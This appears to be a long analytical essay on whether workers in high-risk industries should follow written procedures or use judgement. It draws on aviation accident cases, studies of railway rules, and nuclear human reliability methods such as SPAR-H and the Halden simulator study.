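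Dekker's third argument is that some very safe and complex work happens "without procedures altogether". He cites a 1987 study of US Navy aircraft carriers by Gene Rochlin and colleagues, who reported that little of the process was on paper and that crews learned to fit new aircraft into the ship's routines by doing it at sea. This is the weakest of his four arguments as he states it. Since 1961 the navy has had a programme of standard written procedures for flying, known as NATOPS, with manuals for each type of aircraft and for carrier operations, and it partly credits the programme for the fall in its accident rate since the 1950s. Rochlin's passage is about coordinating a whole flight deck and absorbing new equipment, and much of that process may well have been unwritten. Carrier crews also train almost constantly and have many people watching each operation, so their record is weak evidence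 of what would happen if other workplaces removed their manuals.

The NATOPS manuals do offer Dekker some support of another kind. They warn pilots that the manuals are no substitute for sound judgement and that a combination of emergencies, bad weather or difficult terrain may require them to modify the procedures. The navy evidently sees no contradiction in standardising heavily and expecting pilots to adapt.

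Finally, Dekker argues that following a procedure can be fatal. In 1949 a wildfire at Mann Gulch, Montana, overran a crew of firefighters and killed thirteen. In Dekker's account, which he takes from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, those who died had kept to the organisation's requirement to carry their tools everywhere. But the foreman had ordered the men to drop their tools, so anyone who held on to them was disobeying the most recent instruction. The foreman then improvised an escape by burning off a patch of grass and lying down in the ashes while the main fire passed over him. He shouted to the others to join him, but none of them had seen it done before and they ran on. An advocate of shared procedures could argue that they might have joined him if the whole crew had been taught the technique.

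One such case would be enough to prove that people sometimes die because they follow procedures, and few advocates of adherence would deny it, but how often this happens matters more. Dekker's other example is an airliner that crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998. He relied on a newspaper article for it because the official report had not yet come out.

### Swissair 111

Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11, was flying from New York to Geneva when the pilots smelled something unusual in the cockpit. A few minutes later they reported smoke to air traffic control and turned towards Halifax. As Dekker tells it, the first officer, who was flying, wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, insisted on going through the smoke checklists and put off the decision about fuel. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people aboard. Dekker describes the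 checklist work as "increasingly irrelevant" to what was happening in the aircraft.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the first officer's plan would not have saved those on board. In its final report, released two months after Dekker's article was accepted for publication, the board concluded that from any point after the first smell, the crew needed more time to reach Halifax and land than the fire would have left them. It calculated that they could have landed about 13 minutes after the smoke report at the earliest, and by then the fire had already disabled much of what they needed to fly the aircraft. The fire had started above the ceiling, where insulation blankets caught light, and the pilots could not see how far it had spread. The board thought that, given the signs they had, the pilots could reasonably believe there was no need for an emergency descent.

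So the flight is not an example of people having to choose between following the procedure and surviving. Dekker does stress how uncertain the pilots were, and he asks whether they could have skipped the fuel dumping and still landed. It turned out that they could not have.

The report nevertheless criticizes the checklist. Completing it could take 20 to 30 minutes, longer than the emergency lasted, and the instruction to land came at the end, for crews who had not cleared the smoke. One of the first steps cut electrical power to the cabin, which also stopped fans that had been drawing air away from the cockpit, so smoke and heat could move towards the pilots. The board recommended that crews who smell smoke from an unknown source prepare to land quickly, and that manufacturers shorten the checklists. Both measures would help a crew with a slower fire. They also make what the first officer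 wanted standard practice, so future first officers would not have to argue for it.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard flew into a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. Three and a half minutes later Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

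The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the flight describes a mixture of judgement and procedure, although people often remember it as a triumph of judgement over procedure. Within seconds the captain switched on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. He took over the controls and asked the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, for the checklist for losing both engines. Skiles had just finished his A320 training and had practised the emergency checklists more recently than the captain.

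The ignition was an early item on the checklist, so the captain had only turned it on slightly ahead of time. But he also started the auxiliary power unit, which came much later on the list. The NTSB thought that doing this out of order improved the outcome, because it secured the electrical supply and so kept the computer protections that stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

Skiles went through the checklist from the top. The pilots confirmed that the thrust levers were at idle. They could not reach the 300 knots that gave the best chance of restarting an engine, because they were too low to dive for the extra speed. They had already sent a distress call. Skiles then tried to restart the engines by switching their master controls off and on. The restart failed because the birds had damaged the engines too badly, but nothing in the cockpit made that clear.

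The pilots were still in the first of the checklist's three parts when they ran out of time. Its designers had assumed that a double engine failure would happen at cruising altitude, above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to wait 30 seconds between attempts to restart the engines. The steps for landing on water came near the end, and the pilots never reached them. One was to press a button that closes the valves and openings below the waterline. Investigators thought pressing it would have made little difference, because the impact tore open the underside of the rear fuselage. The first officer did extend the flaps, and asked whether the captain wanted more. The captain chose to stay at the second setting, and the NTSB judged this reasonable.

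He let the speed fall lower than he intended, which left him less able to soften the touchdown and contributed to the damage. The NTSB attributed this partly to workload. It also had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator, and they succeeded in eight of fifteen usable attempts, but they knew what was coming and turned at once. When one of them waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the situation and decide, the attempt ended in a crash. The board concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

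Both crews started with the checklist closest to their problem, but the designers of both checklists had imagined a slower emergency. After Flight 1549, the NTSB asked for a new checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, much as Canadian investigators had asked for shorter smoke checklists. The need to adapt was far easier to see over New York, where the loss of thrust was obvious, than in the Swissair cockpit, where the first sign was a smell that might have come from the air conditioning. One aircraft's safe landing is not enough reason to conclude that its crew had the skill Dekker wants and the other crew lacked it.

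### How experienced people decide

The captain of Flight 1549 considered his options one at a time instead of listing and comparing them. He thought first of returning to LaGuardia, then asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, and gave up each before settling on the river. Experienced people typically decide this way under time pressure, according to the psychologist Gary Klein, who developed his model of recognition-primed decisions from interviews with fire commanders in the 1980s.

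In Klein's model, an experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar kind and so knows which signs to watch, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and which course of action usually works. If there is time, they imagine carrying out that action. If it seems likely to fail, they modify it or move on to the next, and they take the first one that looks good enough. Klein's team examined 156 decisions by fire commanders and found that the commanders had acted on recognition in about four out of five. They had compared options side by side in fewer than one in eight.

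Expectations matter most when they fail. One of Klein's best-known cases is a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and it was oddly quiet. He could not say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He had noticed that the situation was not what he had thought, and someone needs to notice the same thing before departing from a procedure.

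Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, later agreed that such intuitions can be trusted only when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had the chance to learn them from prompt feedback. Fire commanders see plenty of house fires, but hardly any airline captain has lost both engines just after takeoff, and at the time of Flight 1549 airlines practised that failure only from high altitude. Recognition is therefore least dependable in rare emergencies, which written procedures are also least likely to cover.

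### Studying expertise

Researchers who want to train this skill first have to find out what it consists of, and experts are often bad at explaining it. In Klein's critical decision interview, the expert describes one difficult incident, and the interviewer goes back over it to establish a timeline and mark the points where things could have gone differently. At each point the interviewer asks what the expert saw, what they expected and what else they considered, and finally what a beginner might have done. The method can bring out cues that no manual contains, such as the quiet in the lieutenant's living room. But it depends on memory, and someone who knows how the incident ended may remember being more certain than they were. Suchman preferred recordings in her office study because people tidy up their work when they describe it afterwards.

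French-speaking ergonomists often combine the two in a method called self-confrontation. They film people at work, then play the film back and ask them what they were paying attention to at each moment. In some versions a colleague watches too, and the differences between their comments can show where competent people read the same signs differently. The film shows the actual order of events, but a worker can still invent a good reason for something done out of habit.

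Neither method establishes whether the expert acted well. Norros (2004), in *Acting under uncertainty*, judges this using core-task analysis, which she developed from studies of factory workers, nuclear plant operators, anaesthetists and ship pilots. The researcher first identifies the core task, which is what people in the job must achieve and take into account for a good outcome, whatever the procedure or situation. The researcher then observes how people work, asks them for their reasons, and judges their habits by how well these serve the core task. A nuclear operator who follows every step without considering what the readings mean might be judged poorly.

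Norros distinguishes people who interpret the signs in front of them from people who merely react to them. She found that expertise does not simply grow with years in the job. Depending on their habits and their approach to the work, some people develop reflective expertise and others develop what she calls confirmative expertise. An organisation that lets its longest-serving staff decide when to depart from procedure may therefore be relying on people whose experience has mainly confirmed what they already believed.

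## The case for matching the kind of rule to the uncertainty

An organisation can decide in advance where it wants exact compliance and where it wants judgement, and write its rules to suit, instead of relying on its longest-serving staff to decide when a procedure no longer applies. Gudela Grote, a psychologist at ETH Zurich, thinks the choice should depend on how uncertain the task is, meaning how much people don't know about the right course of action when they begin.

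The French distinction between rule-based safety and managed safety helps explain why this takes some design. A company cannot simply add more of each, because measures that strengthen one can weaken the other. If a railway responds to an incident with more detailed rules and stricter inspection, its staff get less practice in working things out for themselves, and more reason to keep quiet when they do. David Woods, an American researcher on resilience, argues in his chapter of Le Coze and Journé's book that pressure to comply leads people to hide their adaptations, so managers cannot learn from them. Relying on staff judgement can also weaken the rules. When experienced staff quietly get round a bad rule, nobody corrects it, newcomers have to learn the real method by word of mouth, and colleagues who follow the rule book can no longer predict what the others will do.

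Railways have traditionally favored rules over judgment. Heimplaetzer (2007) describes the old view of the railway as a "clockwork" that ran safely as long as everyone kept to the rules, which left staff in the field almost nothing to interpret or decide.

### Three kinds of rule

Grote uses a classification of rules that the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste published in 1998. An action rule states exactly what to do, usually in the form "if this happens, do that". *Mind the gap* (Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, 2017) gives the example of measuring the oxygen in a confined space before entering it. A process rule sets out how to reach a decision, perhaps by requiring a risk assessment or a call to a particular colleague, but not what to decide. A goal rule gives only the result to achieve or the priorities to respect.

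Action rules suit tasks where the organisation already knows the right course. If a little uncertainty remains, Grote would keep the action rule but allow some discretion with phrases such as "if needed". She recommends process rules when several courses could be right and the worker must choose using information that emerges only at the time. Goal rules are for situations so uncertain that nobody can narrow the choice beforehand. The rule-writer should also consider who will use the rule, since an experienced professional may be comfortable with freedom that would paralyse a new recruit.

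### A tree on the line

Suppose a train driver on a two-track line comes round a curve and sees a fallen tree ahead. The three rules below are invented, but they show what each kind of rule can and cannot do.

An action rule might read: *Stop the train, make an emergency radio call, and do not move again until the signaller gives permission.* The driver can carry this out within seconds, even on a first day alone at the controls. The signaller knows what the driver will do and can stop trains on the other track. An investigator can easily check whether the driver complied. But the rule requires the same response to a tree as to a large branch the driver could drag aside, and it is no help if the radio is dead.

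A process rule might read: *Establish with the signaller what the obstruction is, which tracks and wires it affects and who can clear it, then agree how the train will proceed.* The rule works equally well for a branch, a herd of cows or a landslip. It takes longer, though, and depends on two people asking the right questions. If neither thinks of the overhead wires, they may agree on a bad plan while following the rule perfectly.

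A goal rule might read: *Protect passengers and other trains first, and restore the service second.* It still applies when the radio has failed and the landslip has carried away the embankment, a combination that rule-writers are unlikely to have listed. It also sets the priority between safety and punctuality in advance. But it contains no reminder for a shaken driver that another train may be approaching on the other track, and a signaller who knows only the driver's goal cannot predict what the driver will do next.

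A sensible rule book would use all three kinds of rule. Stopping and calling are right whatever the object is, so an action rule can cover the first minute. A process rule fits the decision about how to proceed, and a goal rule can serve as a fallback if the driver cannot reach anyone.

The example also suggests a qualification to Grote's scheme, which is that latitude helps only people who can get the missing information in time. A driver who cannot see whether a track gang is working beyond the tree faces great uncertainty but still needs an exact rule. The workers at Tokaimura also needed one, since a goal rule telling them to avoid a chain reaction would have been useless to them.

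### How one railway's rules matched its staff

In *Coordination in high-risk organizations*, Grote, Weichbrodt and colleagues (2008) studied a railway's rules and the people who had to use them. Two raters classified 221 rules on train movements and shunting, which means coupling wagons and moving them around yards and stations. Of the 155 current rules on train movements, 135 were action rules and only one was a goal rule.

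The rules gave more choice to the workers who were less prepared to use it. Twenty of the 28 shunting rules left the worker some choice, compared with 61 of the 155 rules on moving trains. Shunters had relatively little training and were reluctant to take responsibility for using that choice. Signallers and drivers were well qualified but worked mostly from prescriptive rules, which they stretched when something unusual happened. The rule-makers explained that shunting takes place in too many different settings for exact rules. The researchers wondered whether shunting rules also got less attention because a mistake in shunting mainly endangers the shunter, whereas an accident to a passenger train is a political matter.

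They concluded that the shunters needed either more detailed rules or more training, and that signallers and drivers could use more process rules. The regulator had already moved that way on train departures, where nine of the 32 new rules were process rules, compared with two of the 38 old ones. The study covers a sample of one railway's rules and has no accident figures, so it can show that a railway may allocate discretion poorly, but not how much safer it would be if its rules better matched the uncertainty.

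The raters also found that only five of the 155 rules on moving trains gave reasons. Yet people who use procedures seem to want reasons. Grote and colleagues cite a study of the notes an airline pilot had added to a handbook of emergency checklists. Almost 40% of the notes explained why a procedure was the way it was. Someone who knows why a limit exists is more likely to notice when it no longer makes sense or when it matters more than it seems to.

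### Maintaining the rules

Even a well-matched rule goes out of date. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, contrast a top-down view of rules with a bottom-up one. These views closely match Dekker's two models, in which rules are either instructions to obey or resources that workers adapt. Hale and Borys want to keep the strengths of both by having organisations maintain their rules much as they maintain their equipment. Their guidance for IOSH, a professional body for safety specialists, sets out nine steps, according to HSM's *New guidance to help bosses better protect their workforces*.

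In an organisation that already has rules, the cycle starts with monitoring. For example, a supervisor who saw that the mechanic at the Dutch coke factory had left his fire extinguishers at another oven would first ask him why, and find out whether his colleagues did the same. If the rule was sound and easy to follow, the supervisor would enforce it. If it was sound but awkward, or no longer controlled the hazard, the organisation would redesign or scrap it.

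To redesign the rule, the factory would go back to the task and the ways it can go wrong, in this case sparks starting a fire. It would then ask whether a rule is the best protection. Mounting extinguishers beside every oven might work better, because nobody would have to drag them anywhere. If the factory still needed a rule, the mechanics would help to write it, and the factory would try it out and have its technical, safety and legal experts approve it. Managers would then explain the rule to everyone affected and train them to use it and to handle exceptions, such as an extinguisher that is away for refilling. After that, the supervisor would go back to watching how people work and talking with them about it. Hale and Borys put most weight on this regular conversation, because it keeps a rule suited to the job long after the people who drafted it have moved on.

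Some evidence suggests that involving workers in rule-making helps. Grote and colleagues mention case studies of four nuclear plants in which maintenance workers followed procedures more closely where they had more influence over writing them. Lofquist and his co-authors found something similar at a Norwegian company that builds concrete structures for the oil industry, where workers' sense of ownership of the rules depended on how they had been involved in making them. But it is hard to involve a workforce that changes with every project. An executive at the company, which hires thousands of workers at a time, told the researchers, "We cannot go out in the street and ask them what they think."

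In *Safety rule management within railways*, Larsen and Hale describe how an earlier framework of this kind guided interviews about track maintenance rules in the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Britain. Hale and Borys offered their own framework for field testing. Its design is sensible and based on a large literature, but they had not yet shown that organisations using it have fewer accidents.

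### Plan and revise

The rule management cycle takes weeks or months. Woods addresses the same problem over minutes and hours, when a plan stops working while people are carrying it out. He contrasts "plan and conform", in which senior managers specify the work and expect staff to keep to it, with "plan and revise", in which everyone expects the plan to need changes. He calls the second approach guided adaptability.

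The plan is still essential, because people need definite expectations to notice that something is wrong. Suppose the railway plans to hold the train behind the fallen tree until a crew arrives with chainsaws at half past two. At three o'clock there is no crew. If nobody had named a time, the passengers might sit there until evening while everyone assumed that help was on its way. Because the plan named a time, the controllers can see that it has failed. They then have to change priorities, perhaps by cancelling other services to free a locomotive, and make sure the driver, the signaller and the station staff all know the new plan. The "guided" part is the work of people higher up, because the driver cannot cancel another train or send a locomotive, and someone in the control centre has to be ready to do it.

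Woods's best example is the mission control team for the US space shuttle. Its members planned and rehearsed intensively, but assumed that the next fault would differ from any they had practised. To find out whether an organisation is ready in this way, he recommends studying incidents that people handled well, because the way they filled the gaps shows where the plans fell short.

Woods makes very strong claims for this view, including that pressure for compliance inevitably makes organisations more brittle, so that they fail suddenly when events go beyond their plans. The chapter supports this largely with collapses chosen after the fact, and one of them supports the opposite case equally well. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour after a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The US securities regulator found that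 the firm had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. Woods is right that every plan goes out of date eventually, but some, such as the procedure for checking an aircraft's landing gear, last much longer than others.

### Goal conflicts in a Dutch squadron

In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022) looked for the two views of rules in the daily work of a Dutch air force squadron with 55 staff and about 30 aircraft. They interviewed twelve members, all men, about what made their jobs difficult and how they dealt with it. They used the answers to write up 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted. The goals were safety and security, productivity, building expertise, and compliance with the rules.

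Compliance usually conflicted with one of the others, most often productivity. For instance, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork. In 22 of the 33 situations, the staff had developed their own routine to ease the conflict, which the researchers call "local ingenuity". For the land requests, they summarised everything the authorities needed on a single page. Ten of the 22 routines, including this one, were within the rules. The other twelve broke a rule or guideline, and people outside the squadron could not see seven of these. In the remaining 11 situations, the staff had found no way to ease the conflict. For example, an aircraft that had to divert to a civil airport could not take off again after sunset, and the squadron had to find a way to guard it there.

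The researchers judged that 19 of the 22 solutions improved productivity and six helped to build expertise. Four made the work safer or more secure, and four made it slightly riskier. Three of the riskier ones broke a rule. The squadron had tested only one solution for new risks and shared only one with other units.

The researchers identified the view of rules behind each case by scoring it against lists of characteristics drawn from Hale and Borys. The top-down view was dominant in 26 of the 33 original situations, and the bottom-up view in 18 of the 22 solutions. They conclude that organisations resolve goal conflicts better if they combine the two views.

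That may well be true, but the study does not test it, because the researchers did not compare a squadron managed from the top down with one that combined both views. They picked this squadron because they thought it was good at finding local solutions, and they asked its members about their difficulties, so they were bound to hear about rules that got in the way and seldom about rules that worked. They also counted something as local ingenuity only if nobody had designed it into the rules, so it is unsurprising that most of the solutions fitted the bottom-up view. The safety scores are the researchers' judgements of what people told them rather than records of what happened on later flights. The lack of testing and sharing is the more useful finding, because it doesn't depend on the scoring and is the problem that Hale and Borys's monitoring is meant to fix.

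### Who decides, and who takes the blame

All these schemes need someone to recognise when a situation falls outside the rule. A critic can object that this brings back the original problem, since a crew that has misread its instruments will also misjudge whether the procedure applies. Grote and colleagues suggest process rules for deciding when to rely on rules and when people should talk to each other and adjust. But someone has to interpret those rules too, for the reasons Suchman gave.

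No rule can remove that judgement, but an organisation can decide in advance who makes it and what they must check first. In the United States, for example, a licensed senior operator must approve any emergency departure from a nuclear plant's licence conditions. This brings in a second person, who may notice that the first has misread the situation. An organisation can also state a rule's limits in the rule itself, for instance that a checklist assumes the aircraft is above 20,000 feet.

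Giving one person discretion can also create uncertainty for others. On the railway that Grote and colleagues studied, incident reports suggested that signallers sometimes dealt with an uncertain situation in ways that left drivers or shunters, who had less training and less power, with too little information or with information that came too late.

Blame is the harder problem, and flexible rules do not end it. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) observe that investigators commonly begin by looking for a broken rule, and that finding one makes it easy to assign responsibility. A driver who followed a process rule can at least show that they called the signaller. With a goal rule, people are likely to judge the driver by the outcome, and the instruction to "use your judgement" may turn out to have made the driver responsible from the start. The rule book itself would then create the double bind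 that Dekker describes, so it is understandable that the shunters did not want the discretion they had.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues propose that operators who depart from a rule should tell colleagues and supervisors openly, and afterwards go through a debriefing that weighs the action against the goals and risks. In TU Delft's *More openness benefits safety and effectiveness at Defence*, Boskeljon-Horst says she hopes for conversations about local ingenuity "without judgement". A debriefing can meet both aims if it judges the solution and not the person, but that is difficult when the person's commander is in the room. It would help to debrief departures that went well too, so that staff don't see a debriefing as a sign of trouble. Even then, a company can promise only how it will treat its own staff, and a prosecutor may judge the departure differently.

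The revised train departure rules named who was responsible for each step more often than the old ones did, which made responsibilities clearer. But when the railway discussed the change with the affected staff, it found that people might share less information and check each other's work less once a task clearly belonged to someone else.

### Paying for expertise

Flexible rules also cost money. A process rule works only if the people using it know which questions to ask, and a goal rule only if they can work out a safe way to act themselves. Grote therefore insists that organisations combine such rules with education and training. Supervisors need time to watch the work and talk about it, and Woods's approach requires spare people and equipment that managers can redirect when a plan fails. These look like waste on an ordinary day, and industries differ greatly in how much of this they can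 afford.

The danger is that a company will give workers more discretion without training them to use it. Replacing ten pages of exact steps with a sentence about good judgement saves money immediately, but training shunters to use that judgement well takes years. The railway in Grote's study had given its shunters discretion first and was still working on the training.

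## The case for estimating human failure

A railway that can afford either to train its shunters or to rewrite their rules, but not both, needs to know which would prevent more accidents. Human reliability analysis is a way to compare them. Engineers already estimate how often pumps and valves fail, and they spend money first on the ones that add most to the risk. An engineer who leaves people out of this calculation in effect assumes that they never fail.

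Advocates of estimating human failure often cite accident statistics. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that human error leads directly or indirectly to 70 to 90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants. But people design, build, maintain and run all these systems, so an investigator who counts indirect causes can find human error in almost any accident. The percentage also doesn't show a plant manager which of several hundred tasks to improve. For that, analysts need a human error probability for each important task, meaning the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at it under stated conditions.

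### From a task to a risk estimate

The work begins with task analysis, which establishes what people do, step by step, and what they need to do it. Human Reliability, a consultancy, describes the usual sequence in *Human factors safety critical task analysis (SCTA)*. Analysts turn the written procedure into a diagram of goals and steps. They then hold a workshop with front-line staff, safety managers and engineers, and walk through the task where people carry it out. During the walk-through, operators may struggle to find a valve they said in the workshop that they used often. Some procedures are decades old, and operators work from their own notes instead.

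Some sites skip this and copy the procedure straight into a spreadsheet, so they study the prescribed work and miss how it is actually done. The point is sound, although the consultancy sells courses and software for doing the job properly and so has an interest in making it. The consultancy also warns that staff may keep quiet about their shortcuts if managers disapprove of them. Woods says the same about pressure to comply.

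The analysts ask how each step could go wrong. Someone might leave it out, do half of it, do it too late or do it to the wrong pump. They use a list of guide words so that they don't stop at the obvious failures. They then look for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions that make each failure more likely, such as similar labels on two valves or a second task that competes for attention. Often the analysis can stop there because the remedy is clear, such as relabeling the valves.

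Nuclear plants go further and estimate how often crews will fail, because their risk models require those probabilities. The models multiply the frequency of an initial event by the probability of each later failure that must occur before the reactor core is damaged. Suppose a plant loses its normal water supply to the steam generators once in ten years, the backup pumps fail in one such event in a thousand, and the crew then fails to start the last-resort cooling about one time in three. With these invented figures, the core is damaged about once in 30,000 years. If a change cuts the crew's failures to one in ten, the core is damaged once in 100,000 years. The same improvement would barely reduce the risk of core damage for a task that crews face only after a far rarer event, even if they fail at it just as often.

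### A worked example with SPAR-H

A steam generator carries heat away from the reactor by boiling water, so if no fresh water arrives it eventually boils dry. As a last resort, the crew can then cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", which means opening relief valves on the reactor's own cooling circuit and pumping in cold water. Crews prefer to avoid this because it spills radioactive coolant inside the containment building. Suppose the procedure tells them to start when the level in two of the three steam generators drops below 12%, but two of the three level gauges have stuck above 12%.

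SPAR-H, a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses a worksheet to estimate the probability of human failure. The analyst starts with a probability of 0.01 for a failure of diagnosis and 0.001 for a failure to carry out an action, then raises or lowers these figures according to eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. The manual lists several levels for each factor, each with a multiplier.

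Here the analyst might rate stress as high (a multiplier of 2) and the diagnosis as highly complex (5). The procedure doesn't mention stuck gauges, so the analyst rates it as poor (5). If the other five factors are normal, each with a multiplier of 1, the product is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50, which would raise the probability of a failed diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.5.

Simple multiplication breaks down when conditions are very bad, since a product above 100 would give a probability greater than one. When three or more factors count against the crew, the manual therefore requires a correction:

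(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × (50 − 1) + 1) = 0.5 / 1.49 ≈ 0.34

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds instead of the probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Fifty times that is 50 to 99, or 50 failures in every 149 attempts.

Suppose the plant rewrites the procedure to explain how to recognise a stuck gauge and when to start cooling regardless. The procedure's multiplier drops from 5 to 1 and the product from 50 to 10. Only two factors now make failure more likely, so the correction no longer applies and the estimate is 0.10. If the plant instead kept the old procedure but made the diagnosis only moderately complex, perhaps with a better display, the product would be 20 and the estimate about 0.17. On these figures, the new procedure would reduce the chance of failure more than the simpler diagnosis would.

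That depends on the ratings, though. The manual also has a multiplier of 0.5 for procedures that help the crew diagnose a problem from its symptoms. The old procedure was of that type, and an analyst who rated it by its type instead of its fit with stuck gauges would arrive at 0.05, or one failure in twenty. Another analyst might keep the rating of "poor" and add that two false gauges make the displays misleading, which has a multiplier of 50. The estimate would then be 0.96 for the same crew, procedure and gauges. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the estimate depends mostly on the analyst's judgement in choosing the ratings.

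### Running out of time, and reasonable crews that fail

In 2022 the NRC published *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, the manual for a newer method. The method distinguishes between running out of time, which can happen even when a crew knows what to do, and getting the task wrong despite having plenty of time.

For the time part, the analyst estimates how long crews would need and how much that varies, then calculates the chance that a crew needs longer than it has. For the other part, the analyst assumes there is enough time and considers five kinds of mental and physical work, which the NRC calls macrocognitive functions: detecting signs, understanding them, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. Each function the task depends on has its own probability of failure, based mainly on how familiar the scenario is, how good the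 information is and how complex the task is. Further influences add up instead of multiplying as they do in SPAR-H, so weights of 2 and 3 make a failure four times as likely instead of six.

The crew succeeds only if it avoids both kinds of failure. If P(t) is the probability of running out of time and P(c) the probability of a cognitive failure, the total is

P = 1 − (1 − P(t)) × (1 − P(c))

If the chance of running out of time is 5% and the chance of a cognitive failure is 10%, the total chance of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Separating the two helps because they need different remedies. Swissair's smoke checklist took longer than the emergency lasted, so a crew that followed it perfectly would still have run out of time, and more training in reading it accurately would not have helped. According to *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*,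 NRC staff developed the method because analysts now face situations that the older methods were not built for.

The French electricity company EDF uses a method called MERMOS, which assumes that crews usually have good reasons for what they do. Analysts look for situations in which a reasonable crew, given its procedures and displays, would do something that makes sense to the crew but is wrong for the plant. They write up each situation as a short story of a failure.

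In the feedwater example, the crew has heard that a pump will soon be able to supply water, so it concentrates on lowering the pressure to let the water in. Two gauges show a healthy level, and nobody compares the trends until the steam generators are dry. The analysts estimate the chance that these circumstances arise, the chance that a crew in them would carry on in this way, and the chance that it would not change course in time. If these were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the analysts would multiply them and add 0.03 to the total probability of failure. They do the same for every other story they can think of, and add an allowance for those they have missed.

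An engineer who reads such a story can see what to change, and might add an alarm for a gauge that stays still while the others fall. A SPAR-H worksheet that rates the procedure "poor" is much less helpful for this. But all the numbers in MERMOS come from expert judgement, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether 0.3 should have been 0.1.

### Fourteen crews in Norway

Analysts had used methods like these for decades with little evidence on whether the predictions were accurate. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarizes the results of a large test in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews from one nuclear plant each dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, both in a plain version and a harder one. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 defined failures. The assessors reviewed the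 predictions before they saw how the crews had done.

The harder loss of feedwater was much like the worked example, with two of three level gauges giving false readings. Simulator problems left ten usable runs, and only three crews started bleed and feed before the steam generators were dry. Only one of them had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The second had switched on emergency water injection by hand while unsure which procedure to use, and the third had botched an attempt to lower the pressure in the steam generators. In both cases the pressure in the reactor circuit rose until it met the procedure's other condition for starting bleed and feed. Expert raters gave the second crew a score of 4 for its caution and the crew with the correct diagnosis a score of 1, because it had waited too long after spotting the fault.

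The other seven crews started between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. In one of these crews, the operators doubted the gauges but the supervisor disagreed. Two crews had the level trends on their screens and didn't react, because they were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply. Emilie Roth and her colleagues had reported in 1994, from simulator runs with other nuclear crews, that operators still have to work out what is happening while they follow a procedure.

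Most analysts saw that this task would be hard and put the probability of failure above 0.1. Many still put it too low, as they did for the two hardest tasks in the tube rupture scenarios. In one of those, a relief valve stayed partly open while its indicator showed it closed, and every crew that faced this failed to deal with it within the five minutes allowed. One team of analysts had put the probability of failure at 0.025, assuming that diagnosis was over once a crew had entered its symptom-based procedures.

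The teams' estimates also differed from one another, by a factor of about ten in the feedwater scenarios and up to a hundred for the tube ruptures, even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task. No method consistently gave estimates that were too high or too low. Regulators sometimes use a simple method for a first check because they assume it will overestimate the chance of failure, but the NRC found no support for that assumption in these results.

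Many analysts were too pessimistic in assuming that a crew that missed the first deadline, before the steam generators were dry, would be much more likely to miss the later one, before damage to the core. One SPAR-H team had put the chance of missing the later deadline in the plain scenario at 0.06, and the standard adjustment for an earlier failure raised it to 0.19. In the harder scenario, all seven crews that missed the first deadline met the later one. Once the steam generators were empty, the level trends became flat lines at different heights, which made the faulty gauges much easier to recognise. The adjustment raises the estimated chance of failure after an earlier failure without accounting for new information.

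### How much the tests can show

Fourteen crews are enough to show that a task is very hard, but far too few to check a small probability of failure. If no crew fails in 14 runs, the true probability could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.13, so the results would fit a prediction of 0.001 as well as one of 0.1. To show with reasonable confidence that a failure happens less than once in a thousand attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Airlines can observe thousands of ordinary flights, but real nuclear emergencies are rare, and crews have limited time for research simulators.

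The conditions were also somewhat artificial. The crews used screens instead of the panels at their home plants, and worked in teams of three instead of the larger team that would handle a real emergency. The NRC noted that this raised their workload. The researchers had also designed the harder scenarios to catch crews out, so the failure rate of seven in ten can't be used to estimate how often crews fail in general.

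The study is a better test of whether analysts can foresee how crews will get into trouble, and its results on that question are more encouraging. The failure stories in EDF's MERMOS analysis matched much of what happened in the simulator, especially in the harder tasks. Methods that rate a fixed list of factors tended to give less detailed accounts and sometimes missed an influence because it was not on the list. But EDF's better stories did not improve its numerical estimates, which differed less between easy and hard tasks than the stories implied.

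Most methods also assume an average crew, but the real crews differed widely. In the harder tube rupture, crews had to lower the pressure in the reactor circuit. The fastest took a little over two minutes and the slowest more than sixteen. The slowest crew had spent five minutes in a meeting about a faulty pump, and nobody mentioned that they could use a relief valve instead. Although an analyst would have been very unlikely to predict that particular meeting, it isn't hard to predict that some crew will get stuck on a minor fault.

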